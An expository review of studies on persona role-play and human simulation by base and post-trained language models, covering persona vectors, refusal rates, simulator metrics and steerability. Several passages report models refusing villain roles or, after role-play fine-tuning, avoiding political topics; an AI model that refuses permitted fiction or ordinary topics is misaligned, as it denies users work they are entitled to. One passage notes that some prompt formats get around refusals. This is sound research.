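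Base models can score higher by ignoring the instruction. For neutral personas, the base Llama's posts had an accuracy of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for the Instruct model's, presumably because text that follows no particular persona often falls in the middle of the scale.

Shin and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have steered models towards socially desirable traits, since most of the post-trained models were poor at personas such as "careless" and "close-minded". Their results for base models complicate this explanation. Averaged over all tasks, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 0.63 on high personas and 0.28 on low ones. Post-training narrowed the gap, with the Instruct version scoring 0.85 and 0.70. Mistral-7B's gap grew after post-training, from 0.23 to 0.36. Of the two post-trained models, only Llama's had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the explanation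 would lead us to expect its gap to widen. A base model that writes pleasant text by default will score well on pleasant personas, and a comparison with the post-trained version needs to allow for that.

### Following a persona through pretraining

A base model may play a persona badly because the instruction is in the wrong format. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used a format that suits base models better. Their prompt describes a character, Alex, in the third person, for example as someone who sets out to cause harm, and then starts a sentence for the model to finish: "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They tested 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B and 15 of Apertus 8B, two open models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. They studied four traits: evil, sycophancy (telling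 people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor.

The aim was to find a *persona vector* for each trait, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates text showing the trait from text showing its opposite. (Research on the Assistant Axis looks for a similar direction for the assistant's default character.) This works only if the model can write both kinds of text, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues filtered the model's output first:

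1. The model completes 20 situations, each under five descriptions of an Alex who has the trait. It also completes them under descriptions of an Alex with the opposite character.
2. GPT-4.1-mini scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for coherence alone.
3. In a separate prompt, it scores the continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait, or marks it as a refusal.
4. Only continuations that score above 50 on both scales go into the persona vector.

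A checkpoint is labelled "incoherent" for a trait if the continuations written for that trait fail on coherence, and "no persona" if they are coherent but lack the trait. The table shows the results for the early OLMo-3 checkpoints, with "yes" where a vector could be extracted.

| Pretraining tokens | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | incoherent | incoherent | incoherent | incoherent |
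| 8.4 billion | no persona | incoherent | incoherent | no persona |
| 12.6 billion | yes | yes | yes | no persona |
| 21.0 and 29.4 billion | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 37.7 billion | yes | yes | yes | no persona |
| 41.9 billion and later | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Three of the four traits became extractable after roughly 0.2% of OLMo-3's pretraining, which totaled about 6.1 trillion tokens. Vectors could already be extracted from the first published Apertus checkpoint, but it comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of training, which is too late to confirm such an early start.

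The two labels separate failures that a single role-play score would combine. At 4.2 billion tokens, the model can't yet write coherent text about Alex. At 8.4 billion, it writes coherently when told that Alex is evil, but doesn't portray him as evil. The same checkpoint is still incoherent on the sycophantic and impolite prompts, so coherence has to be measured for each type of prompt rather than once per checkpoint.

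The order of the filters also matters. In one continuation produced using a persona vector, Alex advises people to kill, and then the text jumps to a released prisoner, an old friend with a gun, and the police. It scored 91 for evil and 19 for coherence. A judge that scored only the trait would have passed it, but the coherence filter would have rejected it.

Extracting a vector doesn't prove that a checkpoint role-plays well, because extraction requires only that enough continuations pass, and the share that pass generally keeps rising during pretraining. The cut-off at 50 is also less well tested than the human agreement rate suggests. Human raters agreed with the judge on 91% of pairs, but the judge had scored one text in each pair below 20 and the other above 70. Those are easy cases, and a checkpoint near a boundary will produce many harder ones.

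The prompt format made a large difference even at the end of pretraining. With the third-person description, 72% of the pairs of evil and harmless continuations from the final OLMo-3 base model passed the filters, compared with 28% when the prompt gave examples of short stories and 14% when it gave examples of dialogue. A base model tested only with dialogue would seem bad at playing villains, and if later checkpoints did better in the chat format, part of the improvement would come from the change of prompt.

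### What the post-trained checkpoints show

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested OLMo-3 after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning. At each checkpoint they extracted a persona vector, added it to the model's activations while it wrote, and measured how many points the trait score rose.

| Trait | Final base model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
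|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 16.5 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 19.4 |
| Sycophantic | 16.2 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 20.1 |
| Impolite | 38.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| Humorous | 5.3 | 23.3 | 11.0 | 8.6 |

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that SFT suppresses impoliteness, probably because its example answers are polite, and that most of the suppression of harmful traits happens during DPO. The second conclusion depends on taking SFT as the starting point. The effect for evil halves between SFT and DPO, but after DPO it is still slightly larger than in the base model. They think the high SFT values probably reflect easier extraction from models that follow instructions. If so, some of the later drop may have little to do with harm. The effect for humour also halves, although developers don't train models to be less humorous for safety reasons.

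These numbers also don't measure willingness. The prompts used to score the effect contain no persona, so the model isn't asked to play an evil character at this step. The experimenter pushes the activations in a certain direction and measures how much the text changes. That change could be large or small whether or not the model would agree to play a villain.

The extraction step gives a little evidence about willingness. To get a vector for evil from a post-trained checkpoint, Moskvoretskii and colleagues needed coherent text from that checkpoint in which the trait was clearly present. All three post-trained checkpoints must have produced some, so none of them refused the role every time. The "no persona" label would not show how often they refused, since a fluent refusal and an answer that plays Alex as kind both fail the trait filter.

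### Base models that refuse

Leaving refusals out may matter even for base models. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that base models decline harmful instructions quite often, although nobody has trained them to decline anything. They gave 100 such instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection, to three base models and their chat versions: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is called Vicuna. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a typical phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

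On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests. This low rate means that the base models' refusals depended on the content of the request and weren't apologies produced at random.

The exact rate is less reliable. Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a good deal. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense in the official chat format, so they changed the format until it worked. Matching opening phrases also misses refusals worded in other ways. In role-play, it would also count some ordinary dialogue as refusals, since a character who begins a speech with "I'm sorry" may just be apologising.

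Some refusals by base models also leave it unclear whether the model won't or can't comply. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues steered the LLaMA 1 base model towards refusing, using its own activations, it often replied that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help, which they call an "incompetent refusal". A rater would have to decide whether such a reply counts as a refusal or a failure of skill, and the wording alone isn't enough to tell.

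### Where the refusals come from

One possible explanation is that the pretraining data contained chatbot output. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were both trained after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by then the web had plenty of text in which an AI declines a request. Many of the two models' refusals read like a chat model's.

Commenters on the post also questioned whether these were base models in the usual sense. The technical report for Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes pretraining data that included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining data to reduce unsafe output. Kissane and colleagues accepted the point and added it to their limitations. If the commenters are right, part of what looks like a base model's natural behaviour results from choices the developer made before post-training officially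 began.

LLaMA 1 is the main evidence that the two explanations don't fully account for the refusals. Its web data predate ChatGPT, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. One commenter who had blamed filtering withdrew the comment because of this result. The discussion also reports that Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public dataset called the Pile, refused 13% of the requests. It refused all of them when given an introduction describing a conversation between a user and a helpful AI assistant, though many of these refusals were incompetent.

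A simpler explanation fits the older models better. In ordinary text, assistants, human or otherwise, often refuse harmful requests, so a refusal is a reasonable prediction after the word "Assistant". One commenter added that a base model would probably predict much less scrupulous behavior from a "henchman". Nobody in the discussion tested this, but it is consistent with the jump in Pythia's refusals when the prompt described the assistant more fully. The three explanations are compatible, and four models are too few to show how much each contributes.

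If base models refuse because the prompt implies a scrupulous assistant, they should rarely refuse when the prompt is a page from a villain's diary, and the 48% figure would be a poor guide to that case. If they refuse because filtering removed examples of characters who comply, they might do so in any format. Giving a base model the same request once as an assistant and once as a henchman would help distinguish these explanations.

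### Counting refusals when coherence changes

Assuming that base models never refuse would overstate the effect of post-training. In Kissane and colleagues' results, chat training raised the refusal rate by 42 percentage points to 90%, but this assumption would attribute the full 90% to chat training. Comparing checkpoints therefore requires counting the base model's refusals on the same role-play prompts.

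The refusal count also depends on how much of the output is coherent, because nonsense can't be recognised as a refusal. Pythia's refusal rate was 13%, but it often wrote nonsense in answer to the same prompts, so the rate among its coherent replies must have been higher.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early checkpoint responds to 100 villain prompts with 60 incoherent replies, 10 refusals and 30 attempts, and a later one responds with 10 incoherent replies, 22 refusals and 68 attempts. Refusals make up about the same share of coherent replies at both checkpoints, 10/40 (25%) and 22/90 (24%). Their share of all replies more than doubles, which could be mistaken for growing reluctance, but the increase is mostly due to the model writing more coherent replies of every kind, including refusals.

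The share of all replies that play the role describes what a user would see, while the share of coherent replies that do so is closer to a measure of willingness. A researcher can report both only by scoring incoherence as a separate outcome. Counting incoherent replies as refusals would make the early checkpoint appear to refuse 70% of role-play requests.

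## Base models tested as predictors of what a person would say

Base models play personas badly under written instructions, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues' comparison of prompts suggested that part of that failure comes from the format. Researchers who simulate people, for surveys or for testing chatbots, drop the persona instruction. They give the base model a transcript to continue and compare the result with what a real person said next. Base models often do better on these tests than their own post-trained versions.

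### Continuing a transcript, or scoring a real reply

In a continuation test, the prompt is a document that ends just before someone speaks. For a Reddit thread, it contains the title, the earlier comments labeled with usernames, and then the username of the next commenter. The model writes that user's comment. The test suits a model that only continues text because the prompt contains no instruction to play a part.

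A likelihood test needs no writing at all. The experimenter takes the comment that the user really posted and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word). The usual summary is *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability of token i given everything before it. If somebody says "Not today, thanks" and the model gave the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and 1 would mean that it predicted every word with certainty.

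*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two whole distributions. If P(c) is the share of real users who behave in way c and Q(c) is the share of simulated users who do, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × ln(P(c)/Q(c))

Suppose half of real users write chatty requests and half write terse ones, while 90% of simulated users are chatty and 10% are terse. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be 0 if the shares matched. This is the forward direction, which is high when the simulator leaves out things that real users do. Swapping the real and simulated shares gives the backward direction (0.37 here), which is high when the simulator does things that real users rarely do.

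Pretraining lowers the model's average −ln p on a huge body of text, which is equivalent to lowering the forward KL divergence from that text to the model. A likelihood test therefore scores a base model on almost exactly what its developers trained it to do.

### Predicting the next reply

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that a base model behaves like a mixture of possible speakers:

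P(reply) = Σ P(speaker | transcript) × P(reply | speaker, transcript)

If the transcript so far implies a 70% chance that the speaker is a teenager and a 30% chance that the speaker is a teacher, and a teenager would answer "lol" 20% of the time and a teacher 1%, the model should write "lol" about 14% of the time (0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.143). A longer transcript narrows the range of likely speakers. The researchers argue that post-training replaces most of this range with one assistant voice that depends little on the transcript.

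A short description such as "careless" fits many people, so two runs of a good simulator may produce two different careless people. Kang and colleagues do not consider this an error. If they are right, some of the base models' low repeat consistency in Shin and colleagues' scores reflects legitimate variety, and a fair test would need a longer description that picks out one person.

To test the idea, they compared base and post-trained versions of open models on five collections of conversations: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI assistants, and two sets of task dialogues about booking and travel. Each model wrote eight replies per transcript. The base models got only the transcript, while the post-trained models also got an instruction to continue the conversation as the user. The table gives the Reddit results for three of the pairs. "Distinct replies" is the Vendi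 score, an estimate of how many of the eight replies differ in meaning. MAUVE compares the whole set of model replies with the human ones, and a score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable.

| Model | Perplexity on human replies | Perplexity on its own replies | Distinct replies out of 8 | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 13.2 | 19.3 | 6.4 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 23.2 | 6.9 | 4.8 | 0.69 |
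| Mistral-24B, base | 10.7 | 17.2 | 6.2 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-24B, post-trained | 13.4 | 10.4 | 5.1 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 13.3 | 21.2 | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 86.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.78 |

The full results cover six pairs, and the base model had the lower perplexity on human replies in all 30 combinations of pair and collection. The difference ranges from a quarter for Mistral on Reddit to more than sixfold for Qwen3-14B. The effect of post-training on a model's predictions of people depends heavily on the developer's recipe.

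On the booking dialogues, however, both post-trained Qwen2.5 models had slightly higher MAUVE scores than their base models and matched the human order of requests, answers and thanks slightly better. Kang and colleagues argue that a faithful simulator should have about the same perplexity on human replies as on its own, and they say the base models come close to this. But on Reddit, post-trained Mistral comes closer than its base version. The base models' own replies have a higher perplexity than the human ones, which suggests that the base models are more erratic than people.

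In one of their examples, a real user asked a chatbot whether it was ChatGPT 4, got an evasive answer, and then wrote "What version are you". In place of that last message, the post-trained Mistral model wrote "What can you do?", which is bland but sensible, and the base model wrote "How can we make you the me?" A judge who saw only these two replies would prefer the post-trained model, since the base model's advantage appears only over many replies.

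A second example shows the opposite fault. In the travel dialogues, the simulated user has a private list of wishes, one of which is outdoor seating because of COVID. When the travel adviser opens by asking how the user is, the human and the base model both reply that they are doing well. The post-trained model replies that it is in town for the day and wants COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across all the travel dialogues, post-trained models expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of the gap arises because post-trained models tend to copy the wording of the list, and the annotating model detects copies more easily than paraphrases. Even so, a role-play judge that looks for evidence of the assigned traits would probably reward the post-trained model for stating so many wishes, although this makes it a poor imitation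 of a person.

### The same data with the opposite result

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) also measured perplexity on what people wrote to chatbots, and base models without further training did worse than the post-trained ones. Both studies used WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

| Study and model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3 | 5.3 |
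| Naous and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 98.3 | 26.2 |
| Naous and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7 | 26.1 |

The models are closely related, so the reversal probably comes from how each study presented the conversations. Kang and colleagues scored only later turns, when the model already had the user's earlier messages as context. Naous and colleagues included the opening message, which could be about anything. When they added a sentence about what the user wanted, the 8B base model's perplexity fell from 98.3 to 48.1. The way turns were marked may matter too. Kang and colleagues used plain labels such as "User:", whereas the simulators of Naous and colleagues use the special markers of the Llama chat format. If the untrained base models were also given those markers, they were tested in a format that was rare in their pretraining data. Neither study varied the format while holding the rest constant,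 so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. The reversal is still a strong reason not to treat a likelihood score as a property of the checkpoint alone.

The main experiment of Naous and colleagues avoids much of this problem by training both checkpoints on the same task before comparing them. They "flipped" about 344,000 WildChat conversations so that the model learned to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's, and trained once from a base checkpoint and once from its post-trained version. The results for the 8B model follow, with figures for real users where they exist.

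| Measure | From base | From post-trained | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages (higher is better) | 94.55 | 89.04 | 94.01 |
| Overlap with the wording of the assigned goal (lower is better) | 2.69 | 8.88 | 1.68 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score) | 63.54 | 56.96 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote it | 80.21 | 56.54 | 90.15 |
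| Staying in the role of user | 93.95 | 95.45 | – |
| Keeping to the assigned goal | 94.65 | 97.75 | – |

The base checkpoint scores better on the four measures of style and timing. The post-trained checkpoint is slightly ahead in the last two rows, which are closer to role-play. In the first of these tests, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A simulator that supplies the answer has reverted to the assistant's role. In the second, the assistant proposes a different topic, and the simulator should keep to its own question. The 1B models show the same pattern, with nearly equal role scores and goal scores of 93.55 for base and 98.00 for post-trained.

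The role measure also gives some evidence about disposition. When a prompt told the models to play the user, Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed in role 63% of the time and GPT-4o only 39%. After the flipped training, the same Llama checkpoint stayed in role 95% of the time, so its earlier lapses can't have been due to a lasting inability. They might have come from a habit of helping, which the new training removed, or from too little practice, which it corrected. The result can't distinguish these explanations because the fine-tuning used so many examples. The scores also don't describe the base model as it comes out of pretraining, since both simulators had been through the same extra training.

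### Whole conversations

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared how real and simulated users behaved over full conversations. A simulator received a goal from a real WildChat conversation and pursued it with an assistant. Another language model then described the simulated user's behaviour, including how it made requests, gave background and phrased things. The researchers sorted these descriptions and descriptions of 5,000 real conversations into 500 clusters, then used KL divergence to measure how differently real and simulated users were distributed across the clusters.

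Most of the 24 simulators in the main comparison were post-trained models, but a side experiment on writing tasks compared one base model with its post-trained counterpart. Qwen3.5-4B-Base had a forward KL of 0.554 and a backward KL of 0.555, compared with 0.597 and 0.609 for the post-trained Qwen3.5-4B. The base model's lower backward value suggests that its forward result wasn't due to random, rambling behaviour, which might lower forward KL by spreading its users over more clusters but should raise backward KL.

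The base model's gap from real users was only about 7% smaller than its post-trained version's, taking the 0.016 difference between two matched samples of real users as the baseline. Mehri and colleagues call the result preliminary because it covers one pair of models and one task. The scores are also puzzling. The third reported measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL values. For the base model that limit is 0.28, but the reported value is 0.557. Perhaps the published KL values compare each distribution with the average of the two. The base model did better on all three measures, so the direction of the result is probably sound, but the values shouldn't be compared with KL divergences from elsewhere.

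The experiment used the same set-up for both models, including a written instruction to act as a user with a goal. The base model did better even without a format designed for it. This fits poorly with Shin and colleagues' results for older base models. The difference may arise because recent base models have seen more instructions during pretraining, or because a user's manner is easier to imitate than a named personality trait.

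### Speaking as a group and describing it

A model may represent what a group of people thinks but still do poorly at answering as its members would. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tests these two abilities separately. In *emulation*, the model answers a question many times as a member of the group, and the experimenter counts the answers. In *estimation*, the model directly states what percentage of the group would choose each option.

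The test used 59 questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center survey, and ran each for the public as a whole and for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants. For emulation, base models continued an interview transcript, while post-trained models were told to act as a participant. Both answered in their own words, and a judge model matched each answer to one of the four survey options. The errors below are total variation distances, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the model's distribution to match the real one. A model that gave every option 25% would have an error of 0.271.

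| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were better emulators than post-trained models in every pair, though by this measure they barely beat the uniform guess. They look better on a second measure that penalises near misses less, beating the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons. Post-trained models were better estimators in the two larger pairs, and the 7B pair was about even.

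The most relevant result for role-play is that the post-trained 32B model was off by 0.185 when it described the groups and by 0.427 when it spoke as their members. Not knowing the groups' opinions therefore can't explain most of its poor emulation. Refusal isn't an obvious explanation either, because the questions are about ordinary economic opinions. Post-training seems to have changed how the model uses information it still has.

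Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the model may be writing an Assistant who imitates a Democrat, in line with Marks and colleagues' hypothesis, and that this extra layer flattens the answers. They also offer a simpler explanation, that post-training makes output less random. Post-trained models exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Either explanation could account for the exaggeration. An Assistant might overplay each group, as a bad actor would, but less random output can also widen differences. If 55% of one group and 45% of another favour a tax, and a model always gives each group's more common answer, a difference of 10 points becomes one of 100. A judge might mistake this for a vivid portrayal of both groups.

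### What prediction scores miss in role-play

Most of these tests are much easier than keeping up a character. Kang and colleagues gave the model a real conversation up to the reply it had to write, so its own mistakes never accumulated. They acknowledge that base models can stray from the subject and may lose track of a speaker's state of mind over a long conversation. Their remedy is a "tandem", in which the base model writes several candidate replies and a post-trained model picks one without changing it. On the booking dialogues, the tandem's pattern of requests and answers was closer to the human one than any single model's. This result shows that the base model's candidates included good replies, but the tandem's score also depends on the selector's skill, so it can't be used as the base model's score for role-play ability.

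Naous and colleagues had similar problems in longer simulations. Even their trained 8B simulator needed filters that discarded repeated messages and any message over 25 words. Playing a villain who has to scheme for twenty turns would be far harder for the model, and none of the four studies tests anything like it.

Likelihood scores can also penalise a post-trained model for confidence alone. Suppose people answer "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average perplexity of 1.96. A model that gives 96% and 4% has a perplexity of 3.71, even though its most likely answer is the same. The second model is worse for simulating a population, but it may not be worse for playing one character convincingly.

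Willingness has little effect on perplexity. Suppose a villain's line is 20 tokens long and a checkpoint would open with a refusal 40% of the time. The line's first token loses 40% of its probability, but the model may predict the remaining tokens as well as before. Perplexity then rises by a factor of (1/0.6)^(1/20), or less than 3%. Even if the checkpoint refused 99 times out of 100, perplexity would rise by only 26%. Softening, by contrast, can affect the whole line. If every token became 20% less likely, perplexity would rise by 25%, almost as much as for near-total refusal. Reporting the first few tokens separately from the rest would help distinguish refusal from softening, and would make likelihood a useful measure of whether a checkpoint can still predict a villain's speech once it has begun.

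### Testing every checkpoint in both formats

Kang and colleagues and Grief-Albert and colleagues gave transcripts to base models and instructions to post-trained ones, so the differences they found can't be attributed to the checkpoint or the format alone. Mehri and colleagues kept the format fixed, but for only one pair of checkpoints. A natural control is to run every checkpoint in every format. The table shows invented results for villain roles, with the share of prompts each checkpoint attempts and the share of those attempts that are convincing.

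| Checkpoint | Written instruction | Script to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Base | attempts 45%, convinces in 40% of them | attempts 90%, convinces in 70% of them |
| Post-trained | attempts 60%, convinces in 80% of them | attempts 85%, convinces in 75% of them |

When both checkpoints are given the instruction, post-training appears to double the model's skill, from 40% to 80%. When each checkpoint is given the format that suits it, skill rises only from 70% to 80%, so most of the apparent gain came from learning to use instructions. Both figures are worth reporting, because the first is the improvement a user who types an instruction will see, and the second is the better estimate of the change in role-play ability.

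Willingness has to be compared within one column. In the instruction column, attempts rise from 45% for the base model to 60% for the post-trained model, but many of the base model's non-attempts are probably documents of some other kind. In the script column, where both checkpoints mostly produce a scene, attempts fall slightly, from 90% to 85%. The post-trained model attempts villains 25 percentage points more often in a script than under an instruction, which suggests that much of its reluctance depends on being addressed as an assistant.

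Both formats should contain the same facts and sample lines about the character, because otherwise the comparison would test information as well as format. Each checkpoint should get the same number of candidate formats, since the best of ten will usually beat the best of two by luck. The researcher should choose among them using benign personas and then keep that choice for the villains, because choosing on the villains would favour whichever format best gets around a refusal. Sampling settings need similar care, since a setting that helps one checkpoint may make another incoherent. Grief-Albert and colleagues, for example, raised the randomness of their post-trained models to encourage variety.

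## Checkpoints trained from the same starting model

Checkpoints trained from the same model share an architecture and a pretraining run, so a difference in their role-play can't be due to one having more novels in its pretraining data. They differ only in their later training, and a researcher who runs that training can change one thing at a time.

A single stage of training usually changes both ability and willingness, along with style and instruction following, so comparing checkpoints trained from the same starting model does not separate the two. The stage-by-stage scores in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* are an example. The developers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on dialogues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet played game characters, sometimes with simulated users who tried to make it break character. After a round of reinforcement learning, they trained a fresh copy of the original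 Qwen3-8B to imitate the specialised model (distillation).

| Measure (0 to 100) | Qwen3-8B at the start | After fine-tuning | After the first distillation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character consistency | 85.3 | 86.2 | 86.6 |
| Avoiding political topics | 82.0 | 97.7 | 98.2 |
| Resisting attempts to break the role | 42.5 | 73.5 | 78.5 |
| Function calling (using software tools) | 24.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |

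Fine-tuning meant to improve role-play barely changed how consistently the model played its characters, but it made the model much more likely to avoid politics and halved its function-calling score. The developers attribute the extra refusals to the role-play data. If the fine-tuned checkpoint played a politically outspoken character worse than the original did, the likely cause would be that it avoids politics.

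### Steering models towards survey opinions

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) compared training methods on a simpler task than acting. They built personas from Pew Research Center surveys, each combining a demographic group with a stance on one issue, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. For each persona, they asked a model to write 50 statements that such a person would agree with and others would not. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement better supported the assigned stance or its opposite. *Steerability* is the share of statements that support the assigned stance.

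Six of the seven models came from Llama 2, in sizes of 7 and 70 billion parameters. Average steerability was 81.1% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 87.8% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), and 90.3% for the models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT and DPO models belong to one family, Tulu 2, so comparing them mostly isolates the training method. The RLHF models are Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which were trained on other data, so their lead of 2.5 points over the DPO models could come from the data instead of the method.

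Liu and colleagues attribute the higher scores after DPO and RLHF to better instruction following in general. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the scores fit other explanations too. GPT-4 had to assign each output to one of two stances, so refusals and irrelevant statements had no category of their own. If GPT-4 split such outputs evenly between the stances, a model that expressed the assigned stance 62% of the time and wrote irrelevant text otherwise would score 81%. The rise after DPO could therefore mean that the model attempted the assigned stance more often, expressed it better, or both.

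Other results in the study bear on willingness. If a model were reluctant to argue against its default opinion, it should be easier to steer towards the answer it gives in a multiple-choice survey. Models were easier to steer towards that answer only 51.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. But the DPO and RLHF models gained most on stances associated with women and political liberals. A general improvement in instruction following would not obviously favour those stances, so training may also have changed which views the models express readily.

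A model can also score high on steerability while portraying a persona narrowly, since repeating one suitable sentence 50 times scores 100%. Liu and colleagues measured semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between a model's statements for the same persona, and reported drops of up to 58.2%. Only GPT-3.5 had diversity low enough for a drop that large, and the study had no earlier GPT-3.5 checkpoint for comparison. From the SFT model to the DPO model, diversity fell by 11% at 70 billion parameters and by 17% at 7 billion, so post-training seems to have narrowed the portrayals, but by much less than 58.2%.

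### Varying difficulty without varying harm

Liu and colleagues also varied how well a persona's group and stance fit together. A persona is *congruous* if belonging to the group makes a survey respondent more likely to hold the stance, and *incongruous* if it makes them less likely to. For example, a liberal who wants a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants is congruous, and a conservative with the same view is incongruous.

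This design pairs each stance once with the group that usually holds it and once with the group that usually doesn't, so the opinion stays the same and only the combination becomes less familiar. This helps with a problem in comparing heroes and villains, who differ in how hard they are to play as well as in how harmful they are. The table averages the published scores by training method.

| Training of the Llama 2 models | Stance only, no group | Congruous | Incongruous | Fall from congruous to incongruous |
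|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 81.1% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 10.7 points |
| DPO | 87.8% | 87.4% | 76.8% | 10.6 points |
| RLHF | 90.3% | 89.6% | 79.6% | 10.0 points |

The DPO models scored about 5.5 points higher than the SFT models on both congruous and incongruous personas. They followed the assigned stance better, but their scores still dropped about as much on unfamiliar combinations. When models failed on incongruous personas, they often wrote the group's usual opinion instead of the assigned one.

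Model size affected the gap more than DPO did. Among the SFT models, steerability was 14.7 points lower for incongruous personas than for congruous ones at 7 billion parameters, and 6.6 points lower at 70 billion. We would expect this if the gap mostly measured difficulty. Politics may be an exception, since GPT-3.5 scored 100% on congruous political personas and 83.5% on incongruous ones but showed almost no gap on race or gender. Political personas may be more incongruous, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or they may make a model cautious. Blander material would let a researcher test difficulty without the risk of refusal.

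For role-play, the equivalent would be a set of unusual but harmless characters, such as a shy auctioneer or a butcher who eats no meat. These would extend the benign-persona control, which otherwise says little about how a checkpoint copes with hard parts. Suppose, with invented scores, that training changes the results as follows:

| Checkpoint | Ordinary characters | Unusual harmless characters | Villains |
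|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 60 | 58 |
| After training | 85 | 76 | 60 |

The gap between ordinary characters and villains grows from 12 points to 25, while the gap between ordinary characters and unusual harmless ones shrinks from 10 to 9. Growing trouble with unfamiliar characters therefore can't explain why the villains fell further behind. Playing a villain might still require a skill that playing a shy auctioneer doesn't, such as planning a deception, so the unusual harmless characters should require similar planning.

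### Rewarding correct answers

Training that has nothing to do with characters or harm can still change a model's role-play. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer, usually to a maths or coding problem, and rewards the model if the answer is correct. Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, trained several versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same school maths problems. Their own method, also called PerMix-RLVR, added a randomly chosen persona to the system prompt for every problem, but the reward still depended only on the answer.

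They measured role-play with PersonaGym, a benchmark in which judge models rate a model's replies, and chose its score for persona consistency as their main measure. They also gave the models a harder maths test, MATH500, under 16 personas such as a physics professor, a carpenter and a kindergartener. The stability score is

stability = lowest accuracy under any persona / highest accuracy under any persona

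| Version | Persona in training prompts | Persona consistency | Average accuracy on MATH500 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 3.19 | 42.5% | 0.619 |
| SFT on standard solutions | No | 2.53 | 34.6% | 0.805 |
| SFT on standard solutions | Yes | 2.88 | 34.2% | 0.880 |
| SFT on solutions in the persona's voice | Yes | 3.31 | 37.4% | 0.591 |
| RLVR | No | 3.06 | 46.8% | 0.675 |
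| PerMix-RLVR | Yes | 3.41 | 47.1% | 0.818 |

RLVR made the model better at maths and its accuracy less dependent on the persona, while persona consistency fell slightly. Oh and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. A stable score is desirable in a maths tutor, but it can mean the model ignores the persona. In their tests of released models, Llama 3.3 70B got 72.2% on MATH500 when told to be "clever" and 67.5% when told to be "dumb". The lower score is arguably good acting if the user wants a dim character rather than correct answers.

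The evidence for a loss of fidelity under RLVR is weak. All the PersonaGym scores match multiples of 1/32 after rounding, as would happen if two judges each gave one whole-number rating to each of 16 personas. If so, the drop from 3.19 to 3.06 is four rating points in total, which could be chance. The drop after ordinary SFT, from 3.19 to 2.53, would be 21 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

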